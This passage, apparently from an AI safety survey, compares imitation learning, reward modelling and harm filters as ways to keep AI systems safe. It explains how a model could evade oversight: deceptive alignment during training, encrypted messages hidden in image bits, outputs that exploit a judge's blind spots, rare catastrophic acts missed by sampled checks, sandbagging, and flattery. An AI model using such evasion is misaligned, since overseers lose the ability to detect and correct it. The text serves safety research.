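where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the model could represent and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward. The length does not appear on its own. If every step can earn up to 1, then $R_{\max}=T$ and the loss grows linearly, as for DAgger. They also prove that no method which questions the expert during training can improve on this for every class of policies.

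Experiments by Foster and colleagues largely support this. On a walking robot and an Atari game, the loss did not grow as the task lengthened from 50 to 500 steps. The loss did grow when small transformers learned to close sequences of brackets, which they attribute to the longer task being harder to represent.

The result requires that the model can represent the expert's policy exactly, which the experiments ensured by giving both the same architecture, and that it uses the same weights at every step, as language models do. If the expert's choices are partly random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length, and questioning the expert does not in general remove that problem. Questioning can still help in some cases, such as when the expert's early choices are complicated but their consequences are easy to correct. Foster and colleagues also point to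 separate results showing that methods such as GAIL, which practise in the environment without questioning the expert, do scale better with length. Human writers vary their choices and may do things that a given model cannot represent, so the theory does not yet settle how much cloning loses when a language model learns from people.

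## The view that an AI is safe if it cannot be told apart from a trusted human

If a policy stays close enough to an expert's, its reward can't fall far below the expert's. When the expert is a person whom the developers trust, the same closeness might also limit the harm the policy does. The argument is that there are things the person would not do, such as taking over the laboratory by force. An AI that did any of them would be acting differently from the person, and a capable discriminator would detect the difference. So if such a discriminator cannot tell the AI from the person, the AI does not do them either.

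This view is appealing partly because nobody has to write down everything people want, which Taylor and colleagues (2016) consider impossibly difficult. They suggest that an AI could instead aim to do what a trusted human would have done after some thought. Even this goal needs careful wording, since an AI might, in their example, operate on the human's brain to find out what the human would have done.

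Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply the argument to human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. An imitator that did both would be easy to distinguish from any human, whereas an advanced imitator should imitate humans well. Cohen and Hutter are discussing behavioural cloning, so their discriminator is hypothetical and takes no part in training. They conclude that anyone who predicts disaster from imitation must justify every step carefully. They consider reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term dangerous, because developers train them to be as competent as possible. They want regulators to treat these agents differently from imitators.

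### What indistinguishability guarantees

The argument becomes exact once it names the discriminators and the situations. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be a set of discriminators that return scores between 0 and 1. The AI and the human are indistinguishable up to $\epsilon$ if, over the same situations,

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[D] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{AI}}[D]\,\big| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } D \in \mathcal{D}.$$

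Suppose that one of these discriminators returns 1 when an action counts as X and 0 otherwise. Its average score is the probability of X, so

$$P_{\text{AI}}(X) \le P_{\text{human}}(X) + \epsilon.$$

This is the three-step argument as an inequality, and it holds only if the set contains a test for X. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a discriminator that can judge grammar but not content. A generator trained against it learns to write grammatical answers that may be wrong.

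The averages also cover only the situations that the developers used in testing. Suppose the human never does X, $\epsilon$ is 0.001, and a chance to do X comes up in one test situation in 1,000. An AI that took every such chance would still satisfy the condition. If the chance came up in one situation in ten after deployment, the AI would do X 10% of the time. In general, if no situation is more than $C$ times as common in deployment as in testing, the bound becomes $C\,(P_{\text{human}}(X)+\epsilon)$. If deployment includes a situation that never came up in testing, $C$ is infinite and there is no bound.

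Total control over humanity is a situation of this kind. In an online discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, a commenter who agrees with its conclusion objected that no human has ever taken total control because no human has been able to. There are no data on what people would do with the opportunity. Another participant replied that most people lose interest in more wealth well before they could dominate anyone, that people usually gain power gradually, and that human extinction would kill their own families. The objector accepted some of this but still attributed the safety of imitators mainly to their limited abilities. That is a weaker kind of safety, because a developer can remove the limits by running the imitator faster, making many copies of it or training it further.

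### Whether an imitator would learn to plan like a human

David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) questions whether training would produce a faithful copy of the human. A flexible model that prefers simple explanations, trained on human decisions, should learn something like the process behind those decisions, which includes planning. But it probably won't learn that process exactly. The result may be a planner whose aims differ from the human's and who could seek power to achieve them.

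Krueger gives the example of a human who plans only a limited time ahead and an AI that infers the same planning without the limit. If all of a task's consequences arrive within a week, a planner that looks one month ahead and a planner with no limit choose the same actions. Recordings of such tasks can't distinguish the two, and the planner with no limit is simpler to describe.

The usual reply is that other recordings distinguish a planner from a model of human behaviour. A planner that would take over the world in pursuit of almost any goal predicts that humans will try to do so, but the humans in the data don't. Cohen and Hutter add that a model has to explain the whole dataset. A model that predicts ordinary human behaviour in most contexts and perfect optimisation in a few is more complicated than one that predicts human behaviour everywhere. People also couldn't assemble a dataset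 of only optimal decisions, because they can't recognise which decisions are optimal.

Krueger thought the first of these replies was very good but did not say it settled the matter. He expects a neural network to learn in bursts, so it might discover planning in general before it learns the limits and habits of human planning, and until then it would plan without them. He also doubts that anyone will have an ideal discriminator in the coming decades, so he is more interested in the imperfect imitators that people will actually build. His post lists reasons to doubt his objection, including that small errors of imitation may be harmless and that developers could choose models that cannot represent planners.

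Under behavioural cloning, nobody acts on the model's outputs while it trains. A period of unrestricted planning is therefore dangerous only if training stops during it, or if the planner can prevent training from removing it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described the second possibility in 2019 and called it deceptive alignment. The model contains a planner with its own goal, which imitates the human during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursues its goal after deployment. A discriminator that sees only training behaviour cannot detect this, because an honest imitator would behave the same way.

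Cohen and Hutter give two replies. The first is that the planner would have to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth and that its outputs during training affect what it can do later. Predicting humans requires neither belief, because everything the planner does to improve a prediction happens inside one short computation. The second is that during training the planner only ever decides that the network should imitate. A constant could replace it, so training should gradually repurpose the planner's weights. They compare this to a network that identifies subjects in images and artists in audio recordings, whose ability to identify artists decays if training continues on images alone. They are less sure of this second reply and call it inconclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture and is harder to make when the planner and the imitating part share weights.

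Their paper rebuts four more arguments that imitators would be catastrophic:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that good prediction requires a component that decides what to think about, and that this component could predict better if it first took control of the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that its choices have only ever affected the computation it is part of. A model of its own actions that stops there explains all its experience, and is simpler than one that connects those actions to the outside world.
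- Yudkowsky also argued, in 2023, that anything able to simulate human planning contains the ability to plan. They agree that it does, but the planning routine only returns a plan for whatever goal and actions it receives as input. Nothing in the argument shows that another part of the system would carry out the plan.
- Christiano suggested in 2016 that a predictor might take seriously the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere generate its data, and that they will insert well-timed errors to gain influence over our world. For every such hypothesis, Cohen and Hutter answer, there is a simpler one that draws the data from the same distribution without the beings.
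- In a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen, a text model comes to believe that it is a character in a story about an AI takeover, and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter point out that human authors can describe such a takeover but can't write a plan that would work. This reply covers extinction, but not the smaller harms that a human-written plan could do if the model had access to the internet.

All these replies are about systems that only imitate, but leading language models also go through reinforcement learning, usually with a KL penalty that keeps them close to the imitator they started from. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, argue that this penalty does not reliably keep a model close to the trusted humans. In unfamiliar settings an imitator can't rule much out, so it gives some probability to actions that the human would never take. If it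 gives one of these actions a probability of one in a million, a model that always takes that action has a KL divergence from the imitator of $\ln 10^6 \approx 13.8$ nats. With a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is about 1.4 units of reward, so the action is worthwhile if it gains more than that. The penalty would be infinite if it were measured against the human's true distribution, but nobody has access to that distribution.

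### Differences that a discriminator can and cannot find

*Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, a page on Arbital, gives one example where a discriminator works well and one where it fails. In the first, humans always solve the Sudoku puzzles and the imitator can't. Checking a solution is easy, so the discriminator learns to recognise the failures even if it could not solve the puzzles itself. The developers find out that the imitation is bad, and the imitator loses reward for each wrong grid.

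In the second example, humans produce photographs of cat drawings, and the imitator produces photographs that look the same but contain hidden messages. Taylor and colleagues describe how the imitator could hide them. The lowest-order bits of an image barely affect its appearance and would normally be random. The imitator encrypts a message with a third party's public key and writes the result into those bits. Without the matching private key, the encrypted message looks like random noise, so even a discriminator more intelligent than the imitator has no effective way to find it.

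Encryption is an extreme case of a general asymmetry. A generator needs only one method to alter its outputs, but the discriminator has to account for every method the generator might have used, just as copying a picture is easier than recognising a copy. The hidden-message example also shows that an AI can act differently from a human without being distinguishable from one. Christian Schroeder de Witt, a computer scientist at Oxford, told Quanta Magazine that statistical analysis can't uncover a message if the relative entropy (KL divergence) between ordinary and message-carrying signals is zero. The AI's outputs then have exactly the same distribution as the human's, and the harm lies in what the recipient can read from them.

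With photographs, the human's outputs at least provide a standard of comparison. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) note that classical detection methods need a known distribution of message-free signals, and that none is available for a language model's written reasoning. They propose looking instead for a gap in usable information between those who can decode the signal and those who can't.

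Scoring by likelihood (the log-probability of the human's answers, as in behavioural cloning) avoids the problem because nobody has to recognise a message. Suppose an image has 100 random low-order bits. An honest model gives each pattern a probability of $2^{-100}$ and scores about −69.3 nats on these bits. A model that puts half its probability on a few message-carrying patterns has only half left for all the others. Its score therefore falls by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats on almost every human image, even though the message looks like noise to anyone but its intended reader. For a language model, the protection also requires that a random number generator outside the model's control picks the tokens.

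Unlike a discriminator's score, a model's likelihood score is hard to interpret on its own, because the best possible value depends on the expert's distribution, which nobody knows for human writing. A wrong Sudoku grid is clearly a failure, but a poor likelihood may mean either that the model is bad or that people's answers vary a lot.

The Arbital page also warns that a system may be able to imitate a human efficiently but not calculate how probable the human's answer was. A generator trained against a discriminator only has to produce outputs, so it can use any algorithm. Taylor and colleagues contrast this with variational autoencoders, generative models trained by likelihood, which can imitate efficiently only with algorithms that can be run in reverse.

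### Why the discriminator cannot look inside the generator

If the discriminator could read the generator's internal state, it might find a hidden message before the generator encrypts it, or the plan behind a harmless-looking action. Some defenders of imitation rely on this access to detect subtle forms of X. If the discriminator is at least as capable as the generator and can follow its computation, recognising a plan that the human would never make should be no harder than devising it.

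An origin discriminator can't use the AI's network activations during adversarial training. Human outputs come without activations, so the discriminator could identify the source of every output by checking whether activations were present, and its score would no longer depend on what the AI did. It therefore has to work from outputs alone, which aren't enough to distinguish a random choice from one that the AI calculated to carry information.

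A separate inspector can still examine the generator if the task is to look for danger rather than to guess whether an output came from a human or the model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) discusses two ways to combine such an inspector with imitation. In both, the model learns to imitate a human who can consult the model, and this assisted human is also the inspector. In one proposal, the inspector periodically examines the model for deception during training. In the other, the inspector estimates the probability of a catastrophe, and training lowers this estimate along with the imitation loss. Hubinger warns that a deceptive model may be able to hide even from a stronger inspector, and notes that a model is certain to become a perfect copy of its target only with infinite data, model size and training time.

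### Meeting halfway

Sometimes an AI cannot copy the human at all, for instance because the human is more skilled. What it does then, Christiano writes in *Against mimicry*, depends on how it approximates an objective that it can't meet. *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning* takes a fairly relaxed view of the danger, since a failed imitator is unlikely to pursue a goal hostile to people. The more pressing problem is that it performs badly. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes that the human work in a way that the AI can copy. (A person who builds block towers too quickly for the AI could build them slowly.)

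The proposal is a game with the three players from his comparison with apprenticeship learning:

- Hugh, the human, always completes the task. Among the ways of completing it, he looks for one that will pass for Arthur's work.
- Arthur, the AI, knows nothing about the task and only tries to produce work that will pass for Hugh's.
- Eva, the discriminator, tries to tell their work apart. She must be capable of learning to recognise whether an attempt at the task succeeded.

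If the game ends with Eva unable to tell Arthur from Hugh, Arthur has learned the task, because Hugh always succeeds and any failure by Arthur would let Eva identify him. Otherwise, the game ends because Hugh can't complete the task in a way that looks like Arthur's work, or because Arthur can't make his work look like Hugh's.

In Christiano's terms, Arthur can learn whatever the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur can do, which may be much less than either can do alone. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, each can cross a room, but their intersection can't because they share no way of doing so. The intersection fails at a task if Eva can learn to divide the ways of doing it into two sets, one that Hugh can't reach and one that Arthur can't reach. If Hugh can use methods 1 and 2 and Arthur can use methods 2 and 3, no such division exists, because both can use method 2. If Arthur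 could use only methods 3 and 4, Eva would separate {1, 2} from {3, 4} and training would fail. The intersection also depends on which methods Eva can distinguish. If she couldn't tell method 2 from method 3, training would succeed even when Arthur can use only 3 and 4, but her failure to tell Hugh and Arthur apart would then be weaker evidence that Arthur's work is safe.

Eva therefore gives Arthur his training signal, as in a GAN, and also shows Hugh which features of his work let her tell it apart from Arthur's. To learn this from her, Hugh has to understand her judgements. Christiano suggests detailed feedback from which Hugh can learn by trial and error, a transparent discriminator, or one trained to explain its verdicts. Hugh may also need help from other AI systems.

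The case for safety is that only Hugh chooses actions for their effects in the world. Arthur is trained to resemble Hugh, so his training does not push him to search for effective but dangerous methods. Because Hugh is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, Eva can treat catastrophic consequences as a sign that Arthur acted, provided she can recognise them. The developers can also reject any action that Eva confidently attributes to Arthur. To go beyond the intersection, they would also need to use trained systems to help train more capable ones, and Christiano is less certain that this would work.

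### Sampled decisions and rare acts

Playing the game for every decision would take a great deal of Hugh's time, so Christiano also describes a version that uses only a sample:

1. Arthur proposes an action. Most of the time the system simply carries it out.
2. For some decisions, which the system selects at random or because another AI suspects an error, everything pauses before the action takes effect.
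3. Hugh and Eva study the situation without seeing Arthur's proposal. Hugh can question Eva to learn how she is likely to judge.
4. Hugh chooses an action that he would want Arthur to take and that could pass for Arthur's.
5. Eva sees both actions and guesses which is whose. If she is right she gains 1 and Arthur loses 1, and if she is wrong the payoffs are reversed.

Training teaches Arthur to choose each action as though Hugh and Eva were going to check it. In principle this gives the right incentive even for decisions that nobody checks, but Arthur learns only from the checks that take place, and a random sample contains few rare acts. If Arthur makes a million decisions, ten of them catastrophic, and the system checks one in 1,000 at random, the chance that it checks any of the ten is about 1%. Arthur also loses the same amount, 1, for a catastrophe as for an odd turn of phrase.

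Rare acts are a problem for every version of the argument. On an even mix of human and AI outputs, the best possible discriminator is right with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{d}{2}$, where $d$ is the total variation distance between the two. If an AI does X once in 10,000 decisions and otherwise behaves exactly like the human, that discriminator is right 50.005% of the time. A random sample of 10,000 of the AI's decisions has a 37% chance of containing no X at all, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one requires a sample of about 30,000. Under likelihood scoring, reserving a probability of 0.0001 for X lowers the average score by only about 0.0001 nats. Yet over a million decisions, the AI would do X about 100 times.

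Pausing when another AI suspects an error, an option Christiano describes, could catch more of these acts, but only if that AI can recognise them. Cohen and colleagues propose that the imitator ask for help when it is uncertain what the human would do. The human would then see the decisions that the demonstrations don't settle, rather than a random sample.

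## The view that the overseer should judge quality instead of origin

Meeting halfway requires the human to work in a way the AI can copy. The human could instead let the AI work in its own way and judge the result. On this view, the discriminator should estimate how good an output is, whoever produced it, and the generator should be trained to raise that estimate. This removes the need for demonstrations but requires a judge that developers can trust.

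### Three ways to use a trusted overseer

Christiano compared the options for an AI that learns from an overseer who is smarter than the AI and makes good decisions. The developers turn each record of the AI's behaviour into a reward between 0 and 1. They want a rule for doing so under which the AI's best strategy is to make good decisions too. He considers three:

- Under direct supervision, the overseer looks at what the AI did and estimates how good it was, or compares two attempts.
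- Under imitation learning, the overseer performs the task, and the AI earns reward for behaviour that resembles the overseer's.
- Under inverse reinforcement learning, the developers infer which reward the overseer is pursuing, then score the AI with it.

Imitation can favour the wrong behaviour when the AI is less skilled than the overseer. In Christiano's example, the overseer always stacks blocks quickly, and the tower stays up 99% of the time. The AI's tower falls whenever it stacks quickly, but it could build a stable one by working slowly. Failing is the better imitation by the usual measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence, because the overseer sometimes drops a tower but never works slowly. The divergence from the overseer is about 0.665 nats for an AI that always stacks quickly and fails, and 0.693, the maximum, for one that always stacks slowly and succeeds. A judge who gives a reward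 of 1 for a standing tower and 0 for a fallen one would favour the slow AI.

Inverse reinforcement learning lacks information in the same example, because an overseer who always quickly builds a perfect tower never shows whether a short, stable tower is better than a tall, shaky one. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) add in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that acting on a wish can be a clumsy way to communicate it. Asking for coffee at eight every morning is much easier than making it oneself at eight for several days in a row. Christiano's more serious worry is that a reward inferred from behaviour usually ends up as a learned function that scores the AI. That function is then a direct supervisor, with all the weaknesses of one.

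Christiano illustrates those weaknesses with an AI that has to draw an original picture and instead copies an existing one with some changes. The AI needs to look at only one picture to make the copy, but a judge may have to consider every existing picture to recognise it as a copy, so even a much smarter judge can miss it. An origin discriminator does no better. The overseer's pictures are all original and the AI's are all derivative, but the discriminator would have to find the picture the AI copied to use that difference.

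Developers can give the judge access to the AI's internal state because the judge, unlike an origin discriminator, isn't guessing who made the picture. If the AI looked at a particular painting while drawing, they can show the judge that painting. This is much harder if the AI memorised the painting in its weights.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, far more than people can rate. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore trained a reward model to predict people's judgements and rewarded the policy with the predictions. Three processes run at the same time:

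1. The policy acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
2. The system selects pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, from the policy's behaviour. A person marks the better clip, calls the two equal, or says that they can't compare them.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the usable comparisons so far.

They asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. To turn comparisons into rewards, they used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. If $r(y)$ is the reward of an output $y$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

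$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)}+e^{r(y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}.$$

Chess ratings follow the same principle, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. For a clip, $r$ is the sum of the predicted rewards of its steps. Training chooses the rewards that make people's actual choices most probable, by minimising

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \log P(\text{preferred} \succ \text{rejected}).$$

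Take the insecure program a, the sound program b and the better solution c from before. Suppose reviewers compare a with b ten times and prefer b eight times. With $d = r(b)-r(a)$, the loss on these comparisons is

$$-8\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} - 2\log\frac{1}{1+e^{d}}.$$

At $d=0$ the reward model gives $a$ and $b$ equal probability, and the loss is 6.93. At $d=3$ it gives $b$ a probability of 95%, but the two reviews that favoured $a$ add so much to the loss that it is still 6.49. The loss reaches its minimum of 5.00 at $d=\ln(8/2)\approx1.39$, where the model gives $b$ a probability of exactly 80%.

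If reviewers also prefer c to b in eight comparisons out of ten, the rewards are 0 for a, 1.39 for b and 2.77 for c. The zero is arbitrary because only the differences between rewards matter. The model then predicts that c would beat a 16 times out of 17, although nobody has compared the two.

With 700 human comparisons per task, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. Their results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. On Q*bert, the policy never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, the policy beat the same kind of reinforcement learner trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car.

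Their main aim was to train behaviour that people can recognise but can't demonstrate. With 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips. It is hard to see how a person could demonstrate this with such a body or write a formula that rewards it. People had to keep supplying comparisons throughout training, because a reward model fitted only to early behaviour led to strange results later.

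Leike and colleagues proposed reward modelling as a general way to make AI systems do what their users intend. The proposal assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. For example, a person can see who won a game of Go without knowing which moves won it, and the reinforcement learner can work out the moves. If the second assumption holds, people can train AI systems on tasks that they can't do themselves.

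### Where this departs from imitation, and where imitation returns

Developers of language models usually begin with a model trained on demonstrations, keep a frozen copy as the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and maximise the average reward minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. One can solve this problem exactly. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

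where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z.$$

The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, which makes the KL divergence zero. Training multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. With the rewards above and $\beta=1$, the factors are 1 for a, 4 for b and 16 for c.

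| Generator | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Original model, used as the reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After training, $\beta=2$ | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| After training, $\beta=1$ | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| After training, $\beta=0.5$ | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Perfect imitator as the reference, $\beta=1$ | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0 |

With $\beta=1$, the model gives the best program 65% of the time, although the expert never gives it. Its Jensen-Shannon divergence from the expert rises from 0.078 to 0.353 nats during training, so it imitates the expert much less closely, but the reviewers judge its programs to be much better. The same objective at $\beta=1$ gave the expert's distribution when the reward was the log density ratio. What the reward measures therefore determines whether this training imitates the expert or goes beyond the expert.

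Reviewers who label quality can rank an output above every demonstration, so an overseer trained on their labels can learn to do the same. Imitators rarely outperform their source, which is partly why Leike and colleagues expect imitation to be uncompetitive in the long run, although imitators might serve as research assistants in the meantime.

Training the reward model is also a form of imitation. Minimising the Bradley-Terry loss maximises the log-probability of people's choices, which is behavioural cloning of judgements instead of answers. Reviewers' random errors average out in training. In the example, reviewers preferred the insecure program in two comparisons out of ten, but the reward model always ranks the secure one higher. However, the reward model does learn errors that most reviewers share. If most of them overlook the security hole, the reward model won't penalise it either.

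*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's research plans, describes several such errors. Reward models tend to favour long answers, perhaps because informative answers are often long, or because tired reviewers judge quality by length. Reviewers may also favour answers that agree with their own opinions, which trains the generator to flatter them.

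The KL penalty is a second source of imitation. In the table's last row, the reference model imitates the expert perfectly and so never gives c. Training can only multiply that zero probability by a factor, so no reward can make the trained model give c. If the reference model gave c a probability of one in a million, c would become more likely than b only if $\beta$ were below about 0.11. But developers can't just remove the penalty, because one that weak also lets the generator move towards answers that the reward model scores too highly.

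Christiano and colleagues started the robots from random behaviour and used no fixed reference model, so imitation entered the training only through the people's judgements.

### What the generator knows and the judge does not

The main objection to judging quality generalises the example of the copied picture. Christiano argues that direct supervision works if the judge is better informed than the generator about what is good, because the generator's best guess at its rating is then also its best guess at the true quality. But a smarter judge is not necessarily better informed, because the computation that produced an output is evidence about it that only the generator has.

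Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the condition more formally. Let $U(y)$ be the true value of an output and $B(y)$ the judge's rating. For the generator to aim at $U$, $B(y)$ must be an efficient estimate of $U(y)$ relative to the generator, which means roughly that the generator can't predict where the judge will be wrong. The page gives examples in which a smarter judge still fails:

- The generator solves a Sudoku puzzle and hands in only part of its solution. The judge can solve the puzzle too, but if there are many solutions, most of the judge's will not match, and the judge can't tell whether the part belongs to a complete one.
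- The generator should produce a random string. Instead it picks an $x$ and returns $O(111x)$, where $O$ is a one-way function (easy to compute, but practically impossible to reverse). The judge can't distinguish the result from a random string. Pictures with hidden messages pose the same problem.

A commenter on the page points out that in the Sudoku case, the generator can prove its output is good by showing the rest of the solution, so the judge can reward it for doing so. In the string case, however, the only short proof is $x$, which shows that the output is bad, and the generator has no reason to supply it.

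The generator also does not have to intend any deception. Training strengthens whatever earns high ratings, so it may favour a way of thinking that happens to trigger a flaw in the judge, even if nothing in the generator represents it as a flaw. Someone who checked the generator's reasoning for a plan to mislead would then find none.

For this reason, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets a demanding standard, which it also calls informed oversight. The overseers should know everything the AI "knew" when it produced the output, and should be correct to endorse the output given that knowledge. "Knew" here includes habits from training that the AI can't put into words, much as a person can act on an unconscious bias. The standard doesn't cover harm that the AI had no way to foresee, such as a new compound with unexpectedly destructive properties.

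A cautious judge could give a low rating to anything it doesn't understand. This would rule out many useful actions, because an action can work reliably for reasons that are very hard to discover. It is also unclear how to apply the rule, since almost every real action has some consequences the judge understands and others it doesn't.

### Transparency, explanations and penalties

The most direct reply is to let the judge see the generator's thinking. Arbital's page notes that this requires the judge to understand something about how the generator is built, and that a solution with weaker assumptions would be better.

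Another reply is to train the generator to explain itself, and to reward it for the quality of its output, plus a bonus for an informative explanation. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders points out that these two parts conflict when a good explanation lowers the rating. Suppose the judge rates a copied picture 0.9 while believing it original, and 0.3 after learning its source. If the bonus for disclosing the source is 0.4, the generator gets 0.7 for disclosing it and 0.9 for staying silent, so it stays silent. A bonus of 1 raises the reward for disclosure to 1.3, but an original picture has no source to disclose and still gets only 0.9, so the generator does best by copying a picture and disclosing the source. The commenter on Arbital's page warns more generally that an agent that chooses its own actions and is rewarded for information will choose actions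 that give it a lot to reveal.

Some reasons can't be explained at all. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of a decision based on statistical patterns in a large dataset that have no short description in words.

If the judge detects forbidden actions only occasionally, larger penalties might compensate. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes a penalty inversely proportional to the probability of detection, following Jeremy Bentham's principle that less certain punishments must be more severe. If a forbidden action gains the AI 1 unit of reward and the judge detects it once in 1,000 times, a penalty above 1,000 units makes the action a net loss on average.

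For the one-way function, the judge could guess $x$ and check the result. If $x$ has 100 random bits, a guess succeeds with probability $2^{-100}$, so the penalty would have to be more than $10^{30}$ times the gain. A generator that learns only from experience would never encounter the penalty. Even if one attempt in 1,000 were detected, the generator would on average collect the gain 999 times before its first penalty.

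### Assisted judging

A judge can also use another AI to find what the generator leaves out. Suppose an AI writes a contract of several thousand pages. A lawyer would need a very long time to check it, but if a second AI flags a few lines as defeating the contract's purpose, the lawyer can quickly decide whether the criticism is right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reviews work in which AI-written critiques helped people notice problems in summaries and catch more bugs in code.

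Leike and colleagues turn this into a procedure called recursive reward modelling:

1. Train a first agent with a reward model on a task that people can judge without help.
2. Use that agent to help people judge a harder task, and train a second agent on their assisted judgements.
3. Repeat, with each new agent helping to judge the next one's work.

For an agent that writes novels, the assistants might summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing the novel. Together, the assistants must cover every aspect of the novel, because the agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent propose how to divide the work and another look for omissions. It is an open question whether the assistants' mistakes grow or shrink from one round to the next.

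In debate, two copies of an AI argue before a human judge, each trying to expose flaws in the other's answer. This addresses the information asymmetry because the debaters have the same abilities and each wins by revealing what the other conceals. It works only if refuting a lie is easier than getting away with one. That can fail when a debater breaks a false claim into many steps, only one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which. The opponent can then only guess where the error is.

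Debate experiments up to 2024, reviewed in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, had mixed results. In several, the judge answered questions about a text that only the debaters could read in full. Debate between skilled people helped the judge there, but debate between copies of GPT-4 did not. Training AI debaters against each other raised accuracy by about 4%. When the debaters had no hidden text, debate did not significantly outperform asking the weaker AI judge directly.

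In *Oversight Foundation Models*, Steinhardt (2026) proposed specialised "oversight assistants", AI systems trained to understand another model and report on it. One could ask an assistant whether a model is trying to solve a task or only exploiting its reward, and in which situations it sandbags (deliberately underperforms). Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* sets out a plan for building one. Developers would write about 100,000 small programs, each an experiment on the model under study, run each program on about 10,000 inputs, and train the assistant to predict the results.

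A program that tests for sandbagging, for example, generates 20 tasks and gives each to the model twice, once with a label announcing a safety evaluation. Another AI rates the skill of every answer from 0 to 10, and the program reports whether the average is more than 1.5 points lower with the label. Since the results come from running the programs, the assistant always trains on the experiment's actual results. But the experiment still depends on an AI's judgement of quality, so a model that can fool that AI can also pass the test.

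## The view that a discriminator should filter outputs for unsafe content

A generator trained on a discriminator's score may learn to exploit the discriminator's mistakes. On another view, developers should avoid this problem by training the generator without the discriminator, here a harm classifier, and using it only to check the generator's outputs. If an output scores above a threshold, the system blocks it, samples another, or sends the request to a different model.

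The main argument for using the classifier only as a filter is that the generator is then not trained to get past it. If the classifier misses 5% of harmful outputs, training the generator on the classifier's scores could make more of its harmful outputs fall within that 5%. Filtering is also practical, because developers can retrain the classifier when they find a gap or change the rules and leave the generator as it is. They can also put different filters on the same generator for different users.

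A harm filter is not a form of imitation, because it can move a model's outputs further from the expert's. In the earlier example, the original model writes the insecure program a 50% of the time, the sound program b 30% and the better solution c 20%. A filter that blocks every a and samples again releases b 60% of the time and c 40%. Since the expert usually writes a, the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the expert rises from 0.078 to 0.407 nats. The filter also doesn't favour c over b, because it removes only forbidden outputs and leaves the relative proportions of the rest unchanged.

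### A blocker that imitates its overseer

In an early experiment of this kind, the filter learned by imitation although the generator did not. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, wanted a reinforcement learner to master a task without a single catastrophe, even at the start of training. A penalty can't achieve this alone, since the agent has to cause a catastrophe before it can learn from the penalty. Their procedure had three stages:

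1. For about 4.5 hours, a person watched an agent play a slowed-down Atari game. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person blocked it, a safe action replaced it, and the agent received a penalty.
2. A neural network called the Blocker trained on these decisions. From the screen and the proposed action, it learned to predict whether the person would intervene.
3. The Blocker replaced the person, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

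The second stage is behavioural cloning of the overseer. The agent copies nobody and learns the game from its rewards.

The researchers chose one catastrophe for each game: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the person and then the Blocker in place, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the rate fell by a factor of 50, from 0.005 to 0.0001 deaths per frame.

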